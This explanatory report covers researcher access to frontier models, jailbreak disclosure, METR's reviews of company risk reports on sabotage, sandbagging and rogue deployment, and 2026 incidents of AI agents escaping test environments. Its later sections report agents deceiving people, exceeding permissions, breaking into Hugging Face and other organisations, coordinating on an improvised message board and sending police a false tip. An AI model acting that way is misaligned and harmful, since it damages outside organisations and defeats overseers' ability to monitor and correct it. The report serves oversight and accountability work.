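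The exercise covered only models that were already public, so it left out GPT-5, which came out in August after the testing ended. Neither company examined the other's training data, checkpoints or internal use. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They think it may be more practical for companies to publish their tests so that other developers and outside evaluators can run them.

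## Access for independent and academic researchers

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Researchers without a contract or contacts at a company don't get this help. They can buy the same API access as any customer and apply for credits to pay for it.

### What the companies offer

Anthropic gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits, and occasionally more, for research on safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The credits cover only the standard models, without fine-tuning or any exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic reviews applications once a month. It receives thousands of them, sometimes in a single week, and does not reply to people it rejects. In 2024, researchers applied by email and could expect an answer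 within a few business days, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*.

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 to spend on any of its public models within a year. It especially wants to help people with little funding. Researchers who receive the money must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

These sums are small for research that needs many queries. If one attempt at a long task costs $5 (an invented figure), a $1,000 grant pays for 200 attempts, or four at each of 50 tasks. The AuditBench experiment used 896 attempts with each set of tools, which would cost $4,480 per set at that price.

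Developers' offers to researchers have barely improved in two years. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared six developers using interviews and public documents. At that time, Anthropic already gave researchers $1,000 on much the same terms as now, and OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application. OpenAI now reviews applications once a quarter and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses a deadline could wait about four months.

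In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for similar programmes at seven companies and found none at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The table shows the current terms for Anthropic's and OpenAI's credits, and the rest of its information comes from the 2025 survey. MATS is a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

| Company | Credits | Deeper access open to anyone | Mentoring |
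|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,000, sometimes more | None listed | Own fellowship, many MATS mentors |
| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 | Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | One MATS mentor |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Weights of Gemma 3, not a frontier model | Many MATS mentors |
| Meta | None found | Weights of its frontier model | None found |
| xAI | None found | Weights of Grok-1, not a frontier model | None found |

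Fellowships offer researchers more money and advice, but not necessarily more access. Anthropic pays and mentors its fellows for four months, whatever their previous experience, and over 80 per cent of fellows in earlier groups produced papers. But fellows work mainly with open models and public APIs, on topics that fit Anthropic's priorities.

Researchers with personal connections to a company can get much more access. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can also ask that person to seek an exemption from the usage policy for them. Harrington and Vermeulen worry that such discretion lets companies favour research that does not threaten them commercially. They don't show that companies choose on that basis, but one of their examples suggests they might.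 In 2024 Anthropic donated API access for ten researchers through a US government programme, for projects related to climate change, and excluded evaluations of Claude.

### The risk of losing an account

Usage policies forbid customers from seeking harmful outputs, but many safety tests require doing so. A company that monitors its users may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker, because both send similar prompts.

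*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

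A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore wait to see what others get away with, choose milder topics, or share their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted the rules changed. It also leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so the problem could be larger or smaller than they suggest. They concede that enforcement at OpenAI was often lax.

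Under its current rules, Anthropic acts when an organisation's rate of policy violations passes a threshold, and it advises research programmes to share one organisational account. A few people testing jailbreaks could presumably trigger action that affects their whole research group, including colleagues doing other work.

Legal action is a less certain threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using legitimate access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think that sending forbidden prompts from an authorised account is arguably just a breach of contract.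 No court had settled the question when they wrote, so a university's lawyers might well advise against sending such prompts.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. One of them, the legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. It also could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which is up to governments.

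The technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this:

- Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse.
- Companies could let researchers appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and restore accounts that they had penalised by mistake.

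Criminals could pose as researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well because it covers only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep safely because the model may already have given dangerous help by the time anyone examines a user's conduct. Approval in advance therefore seems better for the riskiest tests. A controlled setting can also make it safer to lift the usual rules. At a public event during the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, 2,244 people tested models from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked on secure laptops, through APIs designed not to ban them for inappropriate prompts.

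OpenAI came closest to adopting the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour from security research to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. It also lets suspended researchers appeal. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security work, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Google's bug bounty had no explicit safe harbour when Harrington and Vermeulen checked it. No frontier company appears to have fully adopted the technical half of the proposal.

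### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to send it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 experts. Researchers would use a standard form to identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and estimate how often it occurs. A central body would then pass the report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

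*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares one flaw report for many recipients. A report needs as few as six pieces of information, whereas contacting a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. In July 2026 the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but this does not commit them to acting on the reports.

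Each company still has its own rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found concrete ways to report jailbreaks only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy makes sense until a jailbreak is fixed, but they see little public benefit in it afterwards.

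Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but the channel is close to the 2025 proposal and a clear improvement on 2024.

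Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Users can flag a bad answer with these buttons but cannot explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

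Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this debate. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says that even with good contacts, he has no guarantee that a company will act on a finding.

### When companies choose who may use a model

In 2024, money was a bigger obstacle than permission for researchers who wanted to query the best commercial language models. In 2026, some of the most capable models were available only to selected users. Mythos Preview, for example, was limited to partners doing defensive security work. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026) describes similar arrangements at OpenAI, which gave cybersecurity specialists special access to GPT-5.5.

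Under these arrangements, a vetted security researcher may get a version of a model with fewer safeguards, which is more useful for testing than the ordinary product. But an academic who studies flattery or deception by models has no obvious way to qualify. RUSI distinguishes access for governments, outside evaluators and cybersecurity defenders, and an independent safety researcher may belong to none of these groups. RUSI also criticises the lack of published criteria and of any way to challenge a refusal. Even some security researchers with special access do not understand what kind they have.

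Governments can also remove access with little warning. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Any study using Fable 5 at the time had to stop, wherever the researcher lived.

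All this makes it harder to replicate research, meaning to repeat a study and see whether the result holds. Suppose a security researcher with special access reports that a model helps with 30 per cent of a set of harmful requests. A second researcher tries the same requests on the public version and gets help with 2 per cent. Without the same access, the second researcher can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the public version has stricter filters.

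Researchers also lose access to old models when companies withdraw them. Anthropic now lets researchers request some retired models at the normal price, which makes it possible to repeat a few older experiments. This doesn't help anyone check a claim about a new restricted model while the answer still matters. Since 2024, independent researchers have gained better ways to report flaws, but they can no longer be sure they will be able to test the best models, which is probably the more serious change.

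### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. No company can suspend them for testing it on their own machines, and the model stays the same for anyone who wants to repeat the work. They can fine-tune it, read its activations and remove its safeguards. AuditBench depended on this freedom. Open weights still come with terms. Llama 2's licence, for example, ends a user's rights if they use the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

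Mozilla and Epoch AI both estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months. RUSI treats such figures with caution and says that closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult kinds of hacking. The lag adds to the delay from the research itself. If a six-month study starts with an open model that is 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, that model is 10.4 months behind by the end. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the best closed models can by then handle tasks about six times as long as the studied model can. If the study had started with the best closed model, the difference would be a factor of about 2.8. The delay matters most for research on dangerous abilities that appear first in the strongest models.

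Researchers cannot study an open-weight model, however capable, to answer questions about a particular company's product, such as whether OpenAI's filters stop a particular attack, how Anthropic's character training affects Claude, or what people use either company's models for. Access to a model's weights also does not give researchers its training data. Harrington and Vermeulen describe audits that found racist material and images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several image generators. Those audits were possible because the dataset was open.

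A jailbreak that works on an open-weight model may also work on a closed one. To find out, a researcher has to test it on the closed model, which usually means violating the company's usage policy from an ordinary account.

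## Outside reviews of companies' own risk reports

METR has signed confidentiality agreements that let it check some claims that researchers with ordinary accounts have to take on trust. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it used nonpublic material to examine safety claims by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them.

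Nearly everything known about these exercises comes from METR's own accounts, which companies usually saw before publication. METR carried out all of them, and most concerned Anthropic, so they are better evidence of what an outside review can do than of what is typical.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its August 2025 release to judge whether it or its near successors might escape human control with catastrophic results. As part of the testing, METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that this revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

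That second conclusion depends on facts METR could not observe. For example, if OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 during training for writing about deception, reasoning with no sign of deception would be much weaker evidence. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions behind its analysis and asked about them. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

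METR later sent Anthropic a similar checklist and published the questions. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. The main ones were:

- Training did not quietly reduce any of the dangerous abilities METR was testing for.
- The model does no complex reasoning outside the chain of thought, which METR could read in its raw form.
- Nobody directly trained the chain of thought to look readable or acceptable, or penalised the model for reasoning about deception or reward hacking.
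- The company never saw the model deliberately do badly in tests, at any point in training, and ran monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best the company had seen.
- The company has withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

A checklist like this replaces unspoken assumptions with specific statements that a company's employees can recognise as true or false, although it does not prove anything. A company will also find it harder to mislead an evaluator by omission when the evaluator has asked about the exact point. But several items cover only what the company knows, so an honest company can confirm that it has "no known reason" to distrust the model's reasoning and still be wrong.

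OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. In a forum reply on METR's behalf, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a publication that METR did not intend as formal oversight. But readers will find it difficult to hold a company to its assurances without knowing their exact wording.

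### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sabotage here meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model doing poor work on safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

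METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material METR saw. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not reached a key threshold for autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

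Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed Anthropic's interest in secrecy, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filters data, trains its models and changes them between generations. METR agreed that this information was commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and confirmed that the public version marked every cut.

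One redaction did affect METR's assessment. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, citing an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training it. (Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra hardware.) METR agreed that the figure should stay private but asked for a summary of the redacted material, so the public report now says that METR received the estimate. Readers still have to trust the estimate, and METR also had to do so to some extent because it could not verify the figure directly.

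The most useful result came from a follow-up question by METR. Anthropic had said in its checklist answers that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later described the problem publicly in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

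An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is sandbagging. If it is, and training has left its reasoning alone, an evaluator who reads the reasoning has a 90 per cent chance of seeing signs of it. Suppose also that an honest model never shows such signs. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model is sandbagging falls to

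(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If training has taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, the chance of seeing signs might be only 20 per cent. Finding no signs would then leave a chance of about 4 per cent that the model is sandbagging, eight times as high. An evaluator who was wrongly told that training had not done this would be far too reassured, even if everyone had answered in good faith.

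METR also tried to check the written answers against what employees believed. It wanted to interview people who had not seen their employer's responses, so Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. One interview could easily miss an error that someone on a different team would have recognised. METR had also asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, which could be a better check because many more people could notice a false one. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy.

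The review improved Anthropic's report. METR's critique listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, but only 3 and 9 in the published version. METR still thought that Opus 4 might misbehave out of something like instinct, without reasoning about it in words, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would catch this. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model was not very capable.

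Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that this right was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. But METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

### The next sabotage report

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic made five redactions and said it would ask internal and external reviewers to comment on them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five, but thought that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside and that the label on another was incomplete.

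Anthropic privately gave METR information that was not in the report. It said that an AI system it used to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those environments by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

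METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it had more doubts about Anthropic's argument, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests and because the company had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) said in a summary that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

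### A conclusion without enough evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated February 2026, covered a wider range of dangers. One was that a model might automate research and dramatically speed up a technical field. This could upset the balance of power between countries, or cause a catastrophe if the model also had dangerous goals. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low" and said the model was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields.

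Anthropic's earlier tests could no longer support this judgement, because the models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The report said none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

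METR saw the actual survey questions and found serious problems with them. The answer that implied the lowest risk was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40 per cent and chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result, so a survey with these options cannot show that a model is far from the threshold.

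The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Employees could see from its title and introduction that their answers would help Anthropic decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 had first given an estimate higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct errors in only one direction. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five still did not directly answer the question,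 and Anthropic counted that person as thinking the threshold had not been met. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error in its original review.

METR's broader objection to Anthropic's reasoning was that progress could become dangerously fast even if AI had not fully automated research. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people only choose the direction of the research. Anthropic also had not explained why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

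In its review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had privately shared some evidence that was more useful, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

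METR expected Anthropic to respond by correcting its report to say that one employee had never directly answered the question, and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR published an updated review that dropped those two complaints and kept the rest. The corrections would make the report's description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence.

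Three days after this review, METR (2026) published a much larger survey of its own, which asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI affected their work. METR found them through sources such as GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, so the results do not describe the staff of frontier companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

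METR gave reasons to doubt even these answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. In an experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

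A bigger sample alone would therefore not have been enough to support Anthropic's argument, although the company did poll 130 people for the Mythos Preview system card. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much value employees produce, as they may judge it more accurately. For the question Anthropic wanted to answer, METR suggests letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an option below 1 per cent.

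### Four companies in one assessment

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it looked for faults in the company's argument. METR wrote its own argument for the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 after its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents used inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

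The companies gave METR access to their internal models and told it what those models could do and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which facts could become public, and then wrote the joint report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also drew on incidents that companies had reported privately and on eight open-ended challenge tasks.

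METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

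Some of the evidence did not depend on the companies' statements. For example, METR measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, to help judge whether the models needed such reasoning for hard tasks. But METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's correction the year before shows the weakness of such statements, because a company can put pressure on a model's reasoning without realising how much.

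None of the four companies had the right to approve the joint report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

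Any company could also have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company withdrew, so they cannot hold a withdrawal against it.

METR says its need for good relations with the companies was one reason for the silent exit and also made it slower to challenge redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but a customer choosing between them, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would want those comparisons.

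### What METR could check

The table summarises the four main exercises. The third column includes information that the public did not get and, where METR says so, information that METR lacked.

| Exercise | What METR saw | What remained withheld | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's checklist answers | From the public: exact checklist wording, longer extracts of reasoning | OpenAI reviewed the text |
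| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test samples, written and spoken answers | From the public: checklist answers, training details. From METR: a way to verify the computing estimate | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster progress | From the public: most of the underlying evidence. From METR: full records of the follow-up conversations | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
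| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, and information on use and monitoring at four companies | From the public: details that companies removed, not always with a notice | METR, but companies controlled their own information and could leave silently |

The reviews were best at finding faults in reasoning. Once METR had the survey questions, it could show, without having to trust anyone, that the answers did not support Anthropic's claim. METR quoted the key wording, so readers can follow the criticism themselves. Other companies could open their risk reports to this kind of scrutiny with fairly little effort, since it mostly requires documents and someone willing to answer questions.

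Facts about training are much harder to check. In 2025, a question from METR led Anthropic to correct its answer about the chain of thought, but Anthropic investigated the matter itself. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer, and one employee interview would probably not have exposed the problem. Without the grading code and training logs, METR would have needed to question many more of the people who worked on them.

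METR's use of public experience is also a poor precedent for future reviews. Twice in 2026 it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because people had used the model widely without disaster. That evidence does not exist for a model that a company keeps to itself, or for any model on the day staff begin using it. When METR began work on its May review on March 6, Anthropic's staff had already been using the more capable Mythos Preview for over a week. The review, published two months later, explicitly did not apply to that model.

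It is also unclear what happens when a reviewer firmly rejects a company's central claim, because no one has seen it happen. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews of its risk reports, so the company's restraint in using its veto is only modest evidence that it would allow a damning review. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the automated-research review was under way, so people could have asked questions if the review had never appeared. By November 2026, Anthropic was redacting METR's study of the company's research speed far more heavily than it had redacted these earlier reviews.

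The evaluator METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about what any company has or can do, except in official communications. These rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but the outsiders who know most about several companies can then tell the public little beyond what appears in an agreed publication.

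Companies still decide whether most of these reviews happen and on what terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and updated answers to the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. But METR (2026) discloses at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

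## How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

METR's reviews mostly concerned harm that a model might do. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) got out of test environments at several companies and into real organisations' systems. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how long it takes outsiders to hear about a safety failure and who tells them.

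### The victim published first

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the attack earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

The agents were OpenAI's. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI did not know this on July 17, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by its agents, but they did not at first connect this activity with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored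 and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, an alert led responders to similar activity in the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took that installation offline, added protections and resumed the tests on July 7.

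When OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI wrote in its report that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents. They could not have warned anyone about a danger they had not recognised, however open they wanted to be.

The public learned of the incident in stages. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the earlier alerts. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had got into four accounts on other services during the incident. The message board became public at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the missed alerts became public on August 26.

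### How long the delays were

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

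Anthropic later said it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth breach, from January. All four breaches happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the three cases disclosed in July, the partner had not noticed that the tests were connected to the internet either.

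Some incidents became public only because someone other than the company disclosed them first. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. After a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May.

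In October, the Philadelphia police announced that a Claude model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic then published a report that included the case. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg, the report also described 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted on the US State Department's website. The detailed dates of the police tip come from Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, so they deserve some caution.

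The table lists the cases. A dash marks an unconfirmed date, and the dates for Google and for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are less certain than the others.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Those affected told | Public learned | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, though Hugging Face had already found the attack | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
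| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | – | September 10 | – | – |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27, with one organisation still unreached on July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | By October 9 | Philadelphia police |
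| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | – | Before Reuters' report | – | Early September | Reuters |
| Company hacked in a safety test (Meta) | – | – | – | Summer | Meta |
| Google | May | – | – | Around September 19 | The press |

Where the dates are complete, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its three breaches at least 85 days after it happened, then took three days to send notices and three more to tell the public. In the case of the police tip, the company took 72 days to notice and nine to tell the police. The Australian government learned of the Medicare case after 84 days, but without the date of discovery, it is unclear how much of that delay came before the company noticed.

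In their defence, the companies say they came forward voluntarily and needed time to investigate. OpenAI said in July that it was sharing preliminary findings to help people defend their systems, and that it would give details when it had finished investigating. Anthropic stresses that it found the three breaches through its own review, and says releasing more transcripts at that stage would have put the affected organisations at risk.

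Anthropic's missed breach supports the request for more time to investigate, because a slower search might have found it. But a company can warn a victim before it understands the cause. The need to investigate also doesn't explain why nobody had checked the April transcripts by July, and Anthropic concedes that it could have reviewed them more thoroughly. The defence is weakest in the wiki case, because OpenAI had decided against disclosure. On September 16, after that story broke, OpenAI published a framework promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

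### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the Hugging Face case. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to its offices that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They had planned to stay two days but spent six there in all, because OpenAI invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment, as is its usual practice, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits.

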